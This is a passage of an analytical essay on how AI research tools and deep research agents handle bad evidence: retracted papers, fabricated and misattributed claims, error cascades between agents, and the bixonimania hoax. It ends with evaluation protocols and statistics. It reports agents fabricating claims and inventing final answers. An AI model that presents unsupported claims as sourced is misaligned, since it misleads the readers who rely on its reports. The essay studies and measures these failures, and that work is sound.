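A tool could pass the first two questions either by flagging the retracted paper or by not mentioning it. Consensus passed both for nine papers but got at least one of the other three questions wrong for every paper. Copilot had the best result in the overviews but handled only four papers correctly on all five questions. Leaving out a retracted paper is weak evidence that the tool detected the retraction, because it may have failed to find the paper or selected a different one. Labenbacher and colleagues later ran a comparison with valid papers, which the tools found up to 90% of the time, but the comparison used newer versions of the tools.

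A tool failed a paper if it gave even one wrong answer about it, and an answer that called the paper "heavily criticized" without mentioning the retraction counted as wrong. With only 15 papers, the gaps between the general chatbots could easily be due to chance. Labenbacher and colleagues also separately tested OpenEvidence, a tool for doctors, on only some of the papers and report fully correct answers for 2 of 13.

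### Memory and live search

The best tools that search the web probably do much better than Thelwall's offline models, since they can open the journal's page. But these studies used different papers and questions, so their percentages aren't directly comparable. A search also helps only if it returns the retraction notice along with the paper.

In June 2025, MIT Technology Review asked four research tools questions based on 21 retracted papers about medical imaging. Elicit cited 5 of the papers, Perplexity 11, Ai2 ScholarQA 17 and Consensus 18, and none of the tools mentioned a retraction. Consensus then added retraction data from publishers, Retraction Watch and other sources. When the magazine repeated the test in August, Consensus cited only 5 of the papers. Other changes to the tool may have contributed, but the drop suggests that much of the failure came from missing data, which is easier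 to fix than a model's reasoning.

No list of retractions will catch everything, though. Elicit told the magazine that it removes papers OpenAlex marks as retracted but was still gathering other sources of retraction data. Ivan Oransky, who co-founded Retraction Watch, avoids calling its database comprehensive because accurate entries require so much manual work.

The models in these tests all date from 2025 or earlier. Newer models search more often and more thoroughly, so they may well do better, but the problem hasn't disappeared. McIntosh and Agrawal (2026, *When Truth Pays the Disinformation Tax*) asked ChatGPT in October 2026 for trustworthy research on soy labels and taste. It recommended a paper that its journal had retracted more than nine years earlier, in April 2017. Asked for a trustworthy article on a protein that regulates the immune system, it named a paper that another journal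 had retracted in July 2024 for falsified data. Two examples can't show how often this happens.

### Are the retracted claims false?

A retraction withdraws the evidence for a claim, but the claim may still be true. Thelwall and colleagues took 61 claims from retracted papers, such as "Green coffee extract reduces obesity", and asked GPT-4o mini ten times whether each was true. They left out papers retracted only for duplicate publication or ethical violations, because these problems don't necessarily affect the findings.

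About two-thirds of the answers were favourable: 44% rated the claim true or probably true, 10% rated it consistent with research and 13% rated it partly true. Only 1% rated it false. Twelve claims were rated true in all ten answers. Answers on some well-known health topics were more sceptical, and three of the five claims that got sceptical answers every time concerned COVID-19.

Other studies may support some of these claims, so two-thirds isn't an error rate. At least one answer was clearly wrong. The model accepted that *Acinonyx kurteni* was the earliest known cheetah, although the species is based on a single forged fossil and the journal had retracted the paper in 2012. Judging most of the other claims would have required reviewing the remaining evidence. An evaluator who marked every favourable answer as wrong would penalise a model that had found better evidence for the same conclusion.

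There are also good reasons to cite a retracted paper. A historian of science may need to discuss it, and a systematic review may list it among its excluded studies. Some journals retract a flawed paper and publish a corrected version, as they had done for 26 of the 219 papers that Thelwall and colleagues first collected. Labenbacher and colleagues suggest that research tools should exclude retracted papers by default or clearly flag them, and that general chatbots should be allowed to discuss them if they disclose the retraction.

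Human authors also often cite retracted papers without mentioning the retraction. *Reducing the residue of retractions in evidence synthesis* reports that this is true of over 94% of citations made after a retraction in biomedicine. Thornhill finds that about a third of all citations to retracted papers come after the retraction, although the share ranges from 19% to 45% depending on how one separates citations made before from those made after. The scientific literature used to train models therefore contains many examples of authors citing retracted papers as if they were sound.

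### How much retracted trials change medical conclusions

Citing a retracted paper does less harm if the conclusion would be the same without it. Researchers can test this with meta-analyses, which combine the results of several trials, by leaving out the retracted ones and repeating the calculation. It is a form of evidence ablation applied to human summaries. In the simplest kind of meta-analysis, the combined effect is

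Combined effect = Σ wᵢyᵢ / Σ wᵢ, with wᵢ = 1/sᵢ²

Here yᵢ is the effect found in trial i and sᵢ is its standard error, so more precise trials count for more. Suppose a retracted trial found that a drug raised the recovery rate by 10 percentage points, with a standard error of 3, and three other trials each found an increase of 1 point, with a standard error of 4. The combined increase is 4.3 points (95% interval 0.8 to 7.9), which is statistically significant. Without the retracted trial, it is 1.0 point (−3.5 to 5.5), which is not good evidence that the drug works. With 12 of the other trials instead of three, adding the retracted one would raise the combined effect only from 1.0 to 2.2 points.

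The largest study of this kind is the VITALITY study in the BMJ, by Xu, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem*. They found 1,330 retracted trials and recalculated 3,902 meta-analyses that had included at least one of them:

| Change after removing the retracted trials | Share of meta-analyses |
| --- | --- |
| Direction of the effect reversed | 8.4% |
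| Statistical significance changed | 16.0% |
| Both changed | 3.9% |
| Size of the effect changed by more than half | 15.7% |

As in the example, meta-analyses with few trials were more likely to change.

These percentages apply only to meta-analyses that included a retracted trial. A change in significance does not prove that the original conclusion was wrong. Removing any trial, even a sound one, usually makes the result less precise, so some results would have lost significance anyway. A reversal of direction is stronger evidence of a problem, though it can also happen by chance when the effect is close to zero.

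Smaller studies give different estimates of the size of the problem. The French drug bulletin Prescrire describes one in which significance changed in 18 of 166 meta-analyses, or 11%. *The relationship between methodological quality and the use of retracted publications* cites another in which more than half of 22 meta-analyses changed. It also cites a sample of 229 in which removing the retracted studies did not significantly change the results. That finding doesn't necessarily contradict the VITALITY study, because a typical result can stay about the same while a minority change a lot.

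Many reviewers could not have known about the retractions. In the VITALITY study, half of the retracted trials were in print for more than 21 months before their journals withdrew them. CRESS's *retracted studies impact*, a summary of the study that Prescrire describes, reports that 74% of the affected reviews came out before the retraction. Other reviewers had time to check, since *What difference might retractions make?*, which analysed the 229 meta-analyses, found that 68% of the retractions happened at least a year before the meta-analysis citing the retracted paper came out.

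Few authors correct their reviews. In the study that Prescrire describes, journals had corrected or retracted only 11 of 61 affected reviews, and *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine* puts the share of reviews that were corrected at just 5%. An AI summary can therefore cite a review that is still officially valid but includes a retracted trial. Checking the summary's references against Retraction Watch will not reveal the problem, because the trial appears only in the review's reference list.

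A benchmark that takes its reference answers from clinical guidelines may have the same fault. Xu and colleagues found 157 guideline documents that drew on 68 reviews whose conclusions changed substantially without the retracted trials.

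## How one early error spreads through a report, between agents and into the literature

A retracted trial can reach a clinical guideline through a review that nobody corrected. An error can spread in a similar way within minutes in a single run of a deep research agent, because the agent plans later searches around what it has already written. Suppose the agent forecasting the rate cut writes in its first summary that the governor signalled a cut in a May speech, although no page it opened mentions a speech. It then searches for economists' reactions to the speech, finds articles about a possible cut and describes them as reactions. The finished report cites these real articles alongside the false claim, and a reader can't tell that the agent made the claim before it found them. An error cascade is a chain like this one, in which later claims or actions rest on an earlier false claim.

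### Checking every step of a run

*Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (Zhan, Fan and colleagues, January 2026, since revised) introduces DeepHalluBench, a benchmark that examines the steps of a run as well as the final report. Commercial agents show some of their plans, searches and interim summaries on screen. A program collects this text, and a language model splits the plans into single actions, such as "search for the bank's May minutes", and the summaries and report into single claims, such as "April inflation was 2.1%".

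A checker then compares each claim in the report with the pages it cites, and each claim in an interim summary with everything the agent retrieved. If the cited pages don't support a claim but another retrieved page does, the claim counts as misattributed. If no retrieved page supports it, it counts as fabricated, even if it is true and the model remembered it from training.

In the last step, the program links the errors. It draws an arrow from each false claim to any later false claim it implies, and to any planned action that relies on it, such as the search for reactions to the speech. Following the arrows backwards leads to the error that started each chain.

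No existing benchmark could test the checks on actions, so two annotators went through 20 runs by hand, each with about 440 claims and actions. In the first round, they found discrepancies in 71% of the items they reviewed. After Zhan and colleagues revised the instructions several times, the figure was about 4%. If the annotators used the same 20 runs in every round, the error rate on new runs is probably higher.

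### Six agents on 100 difficult tasks

The benchmark deliberately uses tasks that cause errors. Zhan and colleagues ran two open-source agents on 322 questions from three other benchmarks and kept the 25 from each benchmark on which those agents did worst. They added 25 unanswerable questions, made by changing a detail such as a date in an answerable one. The error rates below are therefore probably higher than in everyday use. The six agents tested date from 2025.

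| Agent | Fabricated claims | Misattributed claims | Planned actions built on an earlier error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini | 11.0% | 11.0% | 1.1% |
| OpenAI | 14.6% | 7.5% | 0.6% |
| Perplexity | 9.8% | 12.2% | 0.2% |
| Qwen | 11.5% | 11.4% | 1.8% |
| Grok | 15.1% | 12.6% | plans not visible |
| Salesforce | 10.6% | 21.4% | 0.9% |

For four of the six agents, the two kinds of faulty claim add up to 22% or 23%, but the mix differs. OpenAI's agent misattributed the fewest claims and fabricated nearly the most. As with the judge in *DeepTRACE*, an unknown share of these figures comes from the checker's mistakes. On claims with known answers, the checker was right 95% of the time for general knowledge and 87% for science. Zhan and colleagues also instructed it to accept doubtful claims, which would lower the reported rates of faulty claims.

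Half the tasks had a single correct response. For the 25 altered questions, that response was that no answer exists. Salesforce's agent had the best score on this half, 40%. It rejected 20 of the 25 altered questions and answered none of the unaltered ones correctly. A program that rejected every question would have scored 50%.

### Why chains start early but rarely change the plan

In the Gemini and OpenAI runs, more than 57% of the errors that started a chain came in the first third of the run. Zhan and colleagues suggest that early unsupported claims make later steps more vulnerable. They could trace chains for only one other agent, Salesforce's, which had fewer chains that started early and made over 40% of its errors in the last third.

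The 57% sounds like strong evidence that early errors are especially dangerous, but an error can start a chain only if something comes after it. Suppose errors occur evenly throughout a run, and each has the same small chance of leading to any given later error. An error that occurs a fraction t of the way through then starts chains in proportion to 1 − t, the part of the run still to come. The share of chains that start in the first third is

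∫₀^(1/3) (1 − t) dt ÷ ∫₀¹ (1 − t) dt = (5/18) ÷ (1/2) = 5/9

or 56%. So a figure just above 57% is about what one would expect if early errors had no special power to spread and merely had more time to do so.

The arrows between claims are also weaker evidence of spreading than they look. An error in a model's memory may lead it to write in both its second and ninth summaries that the bank cut rates in March. The program would link the two sentences because one implies the other, even if the model would have made the second mistake without the first. Deleting the early sentence and running the rest again would show whether the first mistake caused the second, just as evidence ablation tests the effect of a source.

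The last column of the table shows that only 0.2% to 1.8% of planned actions relied on an earlier error. This doesn't contradict the idea of a cascade, because the percentage is of all planned actions, most of which have nothing to do with any error, whereas the 57% is a share of the errors that start chains.

The runs that the annotators checked averaged about 155 actions and 286 claims. At Gemini's rates, a run of that size would have about 63 faulty claims and two actions that relied on them. If 20 of the 63 claims started a chain, 12 of them in the first third of the run, 60% of the chains would start early, although only about 1% of the actions would depend on an error. Most of these chains would run from one claim to another, so the 1% wouldn't reflect them. On this evidence, the agents often repeat or extend a false statement but seldom search for something because of it.

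One bad search can still lead to a wrong answer. Zhan and colleagues had a language model read each run that ended in a wrong answer and pick the earliest error that led to it. For most agents, it usually picked a fabricated claim in an interim summary. This is only suggestive, because a model told that the answer was wrong can probably find an error to blame in any run with dozens of them. The commercial agents also often made up a final answer at the end of a run in which the checker had found no earlier errors.

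The agents also relied mostly on what they found first. They used fewer passages from later searches, even when those searches returned more relevant pages, so they may not use a page that corrects an early mistake if they find it late. In a small test on 20 questions, Zhan and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with the stronger GPT-5 in Salesforce's system, and its use of early material barely changed (38.9% and 39.4%).

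They also report that the agents preferred evidence that many pages repeat, which they call homogeneity bias. They grouped retrieved passages with similar content. Among the most relevant groups, the agents ignored 83.6% of the small ones and 74.4% of the large ones.

But a group counted as used if the agent used any passage in it, which favors large groups. If an agent has a 16.4% chance of using any one passage, it ignores a lone passage 83.6% of the time and both passages in a pair 70% of the time (0.836²). The gap could therefore arise without any preference for repetition. Either way, a fact that appears on many pages is more likely to get into the report, even if those pages all copied it from the same source.

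### When later agents correct an error

Many systems divide the work among several agents that read one another's output. An error could grow as it passes between agents, or a later agent could catch it. *Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, June 2026) measured which happens more often.

The experiment used 500 chains of agents to answer questions on ten topics, including vaccines, black holes and the Roman Empire. Half the chains had two agents and half had three. The agents ran on GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3 70B. Each agent received the original question and all the earlier answers in its chain, then wrote its own.

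To score an answer, a program splits it into claims and compares each one with a list of verified facts about the topic. Its score for a claim is

r = ((1 − s) + λψ) / (1 + λ)

Here, s is the similarity in meaning between the claim and the closest verified fact, ψ is the claim's resemblance to typical errors, and λ sets how much that resemblance counts. A language model also scores the claims. The final score, from 0 (best) to 1 (worst), is a weighted average of the two methods' scores.

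The formula for ψ never gives exactly zero, so even a claim that repeats a verified fact word for word scores above zero. The score is therefore not the share of claims that are false. Similarity in meaning is also only a rough guide to truth. "The Western Roman Empire fell in 467" is very close to the correct statement, which has 476, and the language model has to catch such errors.

| Chain | Error score, first agent | Error score, last agent | Factual accuracy, first agent | Factual accuracy, last agent |
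| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two agents | 0.413 | 0.345 | 79.5% | 79.0% |
| Three agents | 0.422 | 0.272 | 78.9% | 76.9% |

By this measure errors shrank, and they shrank more in the longer chains. Jamshidi and colleagues also matched claims between consecutive answers to see what became of each:

| What the next agent did | First to second agent | Second to third agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
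| Corrected a false claim | 31.8% | 38.6% |
| Weakened it | 18.5% | 20.4% |
| Kept it | 24.7% | 17.9% |
| Made it worse | 8.9% | 5.6% |
| Deleted the claim | 10.6% | 12.1% |
| Distorted or removed a true claim | 3.4% | 4.1% |
| Changed the claim in some other way | 2.1% | 1.3% |

Corrections were about four times as common as amplified errors in the first handover and seven times as common in the second. This is encouraging for systems where one agent reviews another's work, but the size of the improvement is doubtful.

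The published averages imply that the models always ran in the same order, with GPT-5.3 first, DeepSeek second and Llama third. For example, Llama's average score over the whole experiment equals that of the last agent in the three-agent chains. The fall from 0.422 to 0.272 could therefore come partly from Llama writing answers that score well in any position.

The pattern of the fall points the same way. Jamshidi and colleagues model the score of agent i as

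hᵢ = αhᵢ₋₁ + δ

where α is the share of the previous agent's error that carries over and δ is the error that the question itself adds. In this model, each change in the score is α times the one before. If α is below 1, as they require for a stable chain, the second improvement must be smaller than the first. By calculation from their averages, the score in the three-agent chains fell by 0.071 and then by 0.079. Differences between the models would explain this more easily than a steady process of correction.

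A separate test with three agents in all six possible orders gives a fairer estimate. The average final score (lower is better) was 0.267 for chains that ended with Llama, 0.295 for DeepSeek and 0.332 for GPT-5.3, so the last model clearly matters a lot. But GPT-5.3 scored 0.418 when it went first and did about 0.09 better after reading two other answers, so some of the correction is probably real.

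Oddly, factual accuracy fell while the error score improved. Jamshidi and colleagues attribute this to later agents also cutting or blurring true details. If so, a longer chain produces a safer but less informative answer. A single agent with retrieved documents had an error score of 0.352, worse than the three-agent chain's, but the best accuracy, 81.5%. If evaluators used only one of these measures, their choice of system would therefore depend on which one they used.

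The experiment also doesn't show what happens to an error that comes from outside the chain. The design includes planted errors and chains of five and seven agents, but Jamshidi and colleagues give no results for them. They tracked only errors that a model made about well-known subjects, which a different model may be able to correct from its training. A false report about last week's news is harder to correct because no model learned the truth in training. In Zhang and Stadie's test with planted reports, the supervising agent seldom overruled the forecasters.

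### An invented disease

Bixonimania, an invented eye condition, shows how an error can spread from a single system into published research. Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, made it up with her team to see whether language models would filter out obvious misinformation. The team published two blog posts and two preprints about it in early 2024, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, which draws on a report in Nature.

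They made the hoax easy to spot. The lead author's name, Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, roughly means "lying loser". The later preprint, *Bixonimania* (2024), reports that blue light from a lamp turned people's eyelids pink. It describes the participants as "made-up individuals" and thanks a foundation named after Sideshow Bob, a villain in *The Simpsons*, for its "work in advanced trickery". It sorts the participants into skin types Q to Z on a scale that runs from I to VI. Two of its references are to 2023 papers about the disease, which wasn't invented until 2024.

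A careful reader who missed the jokes would still have doubted the numbers. The trial's main self-reported result is a three-point rise in pinkness among people who used the lamp. But a table of the participants at the start of the trial already shows a three-point gap, with that group at 7 and the control group at 4.

In April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot described bixonimania as "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini attributed it to too much blue light. ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms matched. Some of these answers were to questions that named the disease, and a chatbot might accept any made-up name it is given. Others were to questions about discoloured eyelids and blue light that didn't name the disease. These answers are stronger evidence because the chatbot had to supply the name. No model could have produced that name by chance, so it must have come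 from the team's texts.

Osmanovic Thunström wanted to show how training data shapes what a model says, but the timing suggests that the chatbots found the material by searching the web. The first preprint appeared only in late April and the second on 6 May, so the chatbots' April answers must have come from the blog posts or the first preprint. A company can hardly collect new text, train a model on it and release the model within a few weeks. The chatbots therefore probably failed to judge a source, much like the forecasters who trusted planted articles.

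Two years later the answers were still unreliable. In *Researchers Invented a Fake Disease to Trick AI*, Tangermann reports that ChatGPT told Nature in March 2026 that the condition was probably made up, then described it as real a few days later.

### From a preprint to a medical journal

In November 2024 the hoax reached a peer-reviewed journal, Cureus. Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra (2024), in *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact*, studied 250 patients with dark skin around the eyes at a hospital in India. Patients with severe darkening averaged 6.6 hours of screen time a day, and those with mild darkening averaged 3.1 hours. In discussing this result, the paper describes bixonimania as "an emerging form" of the condition "linked to blue light exposure" and cites the hoax.

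The citation would have passed every check described so far, because the preprint existed, contained the claim and carried no retraction notice. The server left it up for almost two years, and during that time the only way to discover the problem was to open the preprint and read it. The journal retracted the citing article in March 2026, after Nature had asked about it. The server's withdrawal notice on the hoax preprint, by Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep, is dated 10 April 2026.

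The journal article cited a fake preprint as a real source, but nobody has shown that a chatbot wrote the sentence. Smithsonian magazine infers that scientists who cited the preprints hadn't read them, which is very likely given the jokes. How the researchers found the preprint is unknown. A chatbot may have suggested it, but they could also have found it with an ordinary search for blue light and dark circles and read only the abstract, which is nearly free of jokes.

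The part of the retraction notice that Tangermann quotes mentions "three irrelevant references, including one reference to a fictitious disease", but not AI. One would expect irrelevant references if a chatbot had helped with the draft, but they are also common in papers by people who add citations without reading them, which people did long before chatbots existed.

The article's screen-time figures came from real patients and didn't depend on the sentence about bixonimania. The retraction nevertheless applies to the whole article, so a research tool that drops retracted papers will now drop those figures too. Before the retraction, the greater risk was that the article would lend the disease credibility, because a chatbot could have cited a medical journal for bixonimania instead of a preprint. There is no evidence that this happened, and it would be hard to test now because news coverage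 of the hoax has changed the search results for the name.

### Counting the same evidence more than once

Someone who looked up bixonimania in early 2025 could have found two blog posts, two preprints, several chatbot answers and an article in a peer-reviewed journal. All of them went back to one team in Gothenburg. That many sources look convincing when they agree, but a reader who knows how far they depend on each other can calculate how much evidence they provide together.

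Suppose n sources each estimate the same quantity, and their errors have the same variance σ². If the errors are independent, the variance of the average is σ²/n. If the errors of any two sources have a correlation of ρ, the average also includes n(n − 1) covariances of ρσ², and its variance is

(σ²/n) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The same variance would come from averaging only

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent sources, which is the same discount that applies to Aggarwal's overlapping forecasts. For ten sources with a correlation of 0.8, it gives 10/8.2, or about 1.2.

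When the errors in different sources have a correlation of 0.8, adding more sources hardly helps. A hundred such sources are only as informative as 1.247 independent ones, and the limit for any number of them is 1/0.8, or 1.25. Suppose ten articles estimate next month's inflation, each with a typical error of 0.4 percentage points. If their errors were independent, their average would have a typical error of 0.13 points. With a correlation of 0.8, the typical error is 0.36 points, barely better than a single article's. A system that treats the articles as independent would report only about a third of the actual error.

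Repetition distorts a probability more directly, as when the forecaster counted one report of the governor's speech twice. Suppose a fact doubles the odds of a rate cut, from 1 to 1 (50%) to 2 to 1 (67%). If three articles report that fact and the forecaster counts each article as separate evidence, the odds rise to 8 to 1 (89%).

Over many such questions, that mistake costs more than the fact was worth. If the true chance is 67%, the expected Brier scores (lower is better) are:

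| How often the forecaster counts the fact | Forecast | Expected Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Not at all | 50% | 0.250 |
| Once | 67% | 0.222 |
| Twice | 80% | 0.240 |
| Three times | 89% | 0.272 |

A forecaster who counts the fact twice still does better than one who never read it, but one who counts it three times does worse, even though the fact is true and relevant.

Platt scaling can undo this, like double counting, only if the amount of repetition is the same on every question. When three articles repeat each fact, a correction might turn 89% back into 67%. The same correction would turn a sound 67% into 56% when only one article reports each fact. Repetition in news coverage varies much more than that, since a governor's speech may appear on a hundred websites and a revised inflation figure on only one.

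A repeated report can still add evidence, depending on how much more likely the repeat was if the claim is true than if it is false, given the first report. Suppose a newspaper sees the agency's account of the speech and phones the central bank before printing it. If a cut is coming, the newspaper prints the story 95% of the time. If not, the bank sometimes persuades it not to, and it prints the story only 80% of the time. The newspaper's report then multiplies the odds of a cut by 0.95/0.80, or about 1.2, which raises the forecast from 67% to 70%. A website that automatically copies the agency would publish the story in either case, so its report doesn't change the forecast.

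Merging independent reports does as much harm as counting copies of one report separately. If three reporters had each learned of the planned cut from a different official, and each report doubled the odds, the right forecast would be 89%. Merging the reports would give 67%, which is too cautious. The expected penalty is 0.049 for either mistake. AuditForecast's rule of merging factors with a common cause therefore helps only when the system identifies the cause correctly. News articles often make the common source easy to identify by crediting the agency that supplied the story, but in the article by Banchhor and colleagues, the only sign of where bixonimania came from was a reference number at the end of a sentence.

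## Designing an evaluation that exposes bad evidence

The bixonimania citation would have passed checks that the source existed, supported the claim and had not been retracted. Every test of evidence misses some problems, so an evaluator has to combine several tests.

### What each test can find

The table sets eight tests against the five ways in which evidence can fail.

| Test | Source doesn't exist | Source doesn't support the claim | System didn't use the source | Source is no longer valid | Two sources repeat one |
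| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Looking up the source | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Comparing the claim with the source | Partly | Yes | No | No | No |
| Checking retraction lists | No | No | No | Papers only | No |
| Removing a source (ablation) | No | No | Mostly | No | Partly |
| Adding a false source (injection) | No | No | Partly | If planted | If planted |
| Controlling dates | No | No | No | No | No |
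| Auditing the full run | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | No |
| Tracing sources to their origin | Partly | No | No | Partly | Yes |

Ablation, which means removing a source from the input and running the model again, shows whether the answer depends on that source. It can't test a source the model made up, because that source was never in the input. If two articles report the same fact, removing only one may not change the answer, so both look unused. Removing both shows whether the answer depends on that fact.

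Injecting a fault shows how a system handles it, but not how often the system's ordinary sources contain it. An audit of the full run can find citations to pages that the system never opened, but a system can also cite a page that it opened and ignored. Tracing sources to their origin can find a retracted trial inside a valid review if each article cites its sources.

Date control doesn't detect any of the five faults, but an evaluation of forecasters still needs it because a system that has already seen the outcome will score well however bad its evidence is.

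None of these tests reliably catches a real, current source that is wrong. Injection shows whether a system would treat such a source as accurate. To find out whether it has already cited one, someone has to read the sources it cited and look for independent confirmation.

### A protocol for a forecaster

The safest questions are ones that nobody can answer yet. Evaluators can't compute the Brier score until the outcomes are known, but they can immediately measure the effects of adding and removing sources by comparing the system's own forecasts.

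Questions about past events are quicker to score, but it is harder to keep the model from knowing or inferring the answers. Paleka and colleagues cite a 2021 question about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. A model that knows it is taking the test in 2025 can infer that the answer is No, since a Yes could not have been confirmed before 2026. At least 3.8% of the questions in one published set had this kind of flaw, and at least 10% in another. Using only questions for which every possible answer could have been confirmed by the test date avoids the problem. Stated training cutoffs are also unreliable, so Paleka and colleagues suggest leaving a gap of a few months after them.

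The protocol then has five steps:

1. Save every page the forecaster opens, exactly as it stood, with its address, the time and the search that found it. Save the forecaster's notes and interim probabilities too.
2. Look up each cited source, compare each claim with the saved text and trace news reports to their origin.
3. Make several versions of the saved evidence for each question, some sound and some faulty.
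4. Run the forecaster several times on each version. Run it on the original evidence in two separate batches, because the difference between those batches is noise.
5. When the questions resolve, score the probabilities for each version separately.

Using saved pages in step 4 means that a change on the web can't explain a change in the forecast. For the question about the central bank, the versions might be:

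| Evidence | What a careful forecaster would do |
| --- | --- |
| The original three sources | Forecast 80% |
| The survey of economists removed | Lower the forecast and stop giving the survey as a reason |
| A genuine second survey added, also predicting a cut | Raise the forecast a little |
| A false second survey added, also predicting a cut | Notice the problem and keep the forecast near 80% |
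| A reworded copy of the agency report added | Keep the forecast near 80% |

The false survey has to be detectable. If it looks exactly like a real one and nothing contradicts it, believing it is reasonable. The evaluator could include a page from the polling company's website that lists all its surveys and doesn't mention this one.

The two added surveys, one genuine and one false, have the same length, style and number of economists. If the genuine survey raises the forecast by 6 points and the false one raises it by 5, the forecaster has hardly distinguished between them. Without the genuine survey, an evaluator could mistake a forecaster that ignores all new evidence for one that is good at spotting fakes.

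Across all the questions, half the false articles should favour Yes and half No, and the evaluator should choose which answer each article favours before knowing the outcome. Otherwise the false articles may correct a bias in the forecaster and improve its score.

### A protocol for a literature assistant

Testing a literature assistant requires questions whose answers don't depend on bad trials. The evaluator can start from systematic reviews, check every trial in them for retraction, recalculate the results without the retracted trials, and keep the reviews whose conclusions don't change. The reference answers come from these recalculated reviews.

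For each question, the evaluator assembles a fixed collection of papers and records each paper's status on that day from the journal's website, PubMed and Retraction Watch. In the first matched pair, the collections differ in one paper, which is a sound trial in one collection and a retracted trial of similar size and with a similar result in the other. The collection with the retracted trial should also include the retraction notice, so that the assistant can find it. In a second pair, the retracted trial appears only within a review article. In a third, one collection contains two reviews of separate trials and the other contains two reviews of the same trial.

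The request should be ordinary, such as "Does this drug help people recover?", and should not mention retractions. The evaluator then records whether the assistant used the retracted trial, whether it warned the reader and whether its conclusion changed. An assistant that leaves out the retracted trial may have missed it, so the evaluator also records how often the assistant finds the sound trial in the matching collection.

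The evaluator checks that every cited source exists and supports the claim, but can limit the slower tests to the claims that matter most to the conclusion. The evaluator can remove the source for one of these claims and run the assistant again to see whether the summary depended on it.

An evaluation should report scores for sound and faulty evidence in separate columns, because a combined average can hide poor performance on faulty evidence. If only 2% of questions involved a retracted trial, an assistant that reached the right conclusion 90% of the time with sound papers and 50% of the time with a retracted trial would still average 89.2%.

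### What a simple program would score

Several of these scores have an easy route to 100%, so each needs a second score that exposes the shortcut.

| Score | Simple strategy | Result | Score that exposes it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Calibration | State the base rate every time | Perfect | Resolution of zero |
| False articles rejected | Ignore every article | 100% | No genuine articles used |
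| Influential sources disclosed | Name every source | 100% | Every unused source also named |
| Retracted papers caught | Flag every paper | 100% | No valid papers cleared |

Even a tool built to check references can fail to beat flagging every reference, which gives a balanced accuracy of 50%. The counts that Badalova and Mayr report for five reference checkers give balanced accuracies of 74% for Hallucinator, 73% for RefChecker and CheckIfExist, 63% for HalluCiteChecker and 49% for HalRef. HalRef expects papers in the format of one group of conferences, which may explain part of its poor result.

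### How many cases

If a system invents a source in 1% of its answers, the chance that n independent answers contain no invented source is 0.99ⁿ. This falls below 5% at n = 299, so an evaluator needs 299 answers for a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once. For any failure rate p, the number is

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p), rounded up

| Failure rate | Independent cases needed |
| --- | --- |
| 10% | 29 |
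| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

An evaluator who checks 299 answers and finds no invented sources can be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of answers contain one. This assumes that the check catches every invented source. If it catches only 80% of them, the evaluator would need to find none in 373 answers to draw the same conclusion.

The cases also have to be independent, which 299 claims from one report are not. If an agent misreads a paper, it may repeat the mistake in ten later claims. Suppose an evaluator checks 200 claims in each of ten reports and finds that 10% of the 2,000 are faulty. If faults within a report have a correlation of 0.1, the 2,000 claims carry as much information as 2,000/(1 + 199 × 0.1), or about 96, independent claims. The margin of error is then about 6 percentage points, rather than the 1.3 points it would be if all 2,000 claims were independent.

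Resampling whole reports gives a range for the error rate that accounts for related errors within each report. A program draws ten reports at random from the original ten, allowing repeats, and calculates the error rate across all their claims. It repeats this several thousand times and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. Drawing single claims instead would separate related errors and make the range too narrow. With only ten reports, even the correct range is rough, so checking 20 claims in each of 100 reports is usually better than checking 200 in each of ten.

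*Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (Leung, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested eight language models as citation checkers on 624 citations and calculated margins of error by resampling individual citations. But all 624 came from one long report on 25 topics, so the real uncertainty is probably larger than these margins suggest. Resampling the topics would have given a better approximation.

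Forecast questions that depend on the same event belong in one group. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing over several separate periods and moving the forecast date each time, so that the outcome of an event such as a presidential election is unknown in only one of them.

The number of runs per question depends on what the evaluator wants to know. Identifying the particular forecasts that a source changed without changing the reasons requires many runs. Sarfati and colleagues' ablation test used three runs per version, and by a rough calculation, chance alone might have moved 35% of the forecasts by more than 5 points. Reducing that share to 5% takes 14 runs per version. To estimate the average effect of a false article, one run per version is enough if there are many questions. With 300 questions, the noise between runs adds about half a point to the standard error.

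### When the checker makes mistakes

No one can read every claim in hundreds of reports, so evaluators use automatic checkers, which make mistakes. Take 1,000 claims of which 2% are faulty, and a checker that catches 95% of faulty claims and correctly passes 95% of sound ones:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Faulty claims | 19 | 1 | 20 |
| Sound claims | 49 | 931 | 980 |
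| Total | 68 | 932 | 1,000 |

The checker flags 6.8% of the claims, more than three times the true rate, and only 19 of its 68 flags (28%) are right.

Real checkers can be much worse. Those that Leung and colleagues tested rejected at least 86% of claims with planted errors, even the subtlest kinds, but they also rejected 18% to 47% of the citations that did support their claims. If 2% of claims were faulty and a checker rejected 18% of the sound ones, only about one in ten of its rejections would be correct. The 18% and 47% figures are imprecise because only about 115 of the 624 citations were sound. The two highest-scoring checkers had also helped produce the reference answers used to score all eight, although a person reviewed those answers.

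An evaluator who knows the checker's error rates can correct the total. If s is the share of faulty claims that it catches and f is the share of sound claims that it wrongly flags,

true rate = (share flagged − f) / (s − f)

In the example, this gives (0.068 − 0.05)/(0.95 − 0.05) = 0.02, or 2%. The formula dates from 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models as judges. The paper estimates s and f from claims that people have labelled, and its margin of error accounts for the uncertainty in those estimates.

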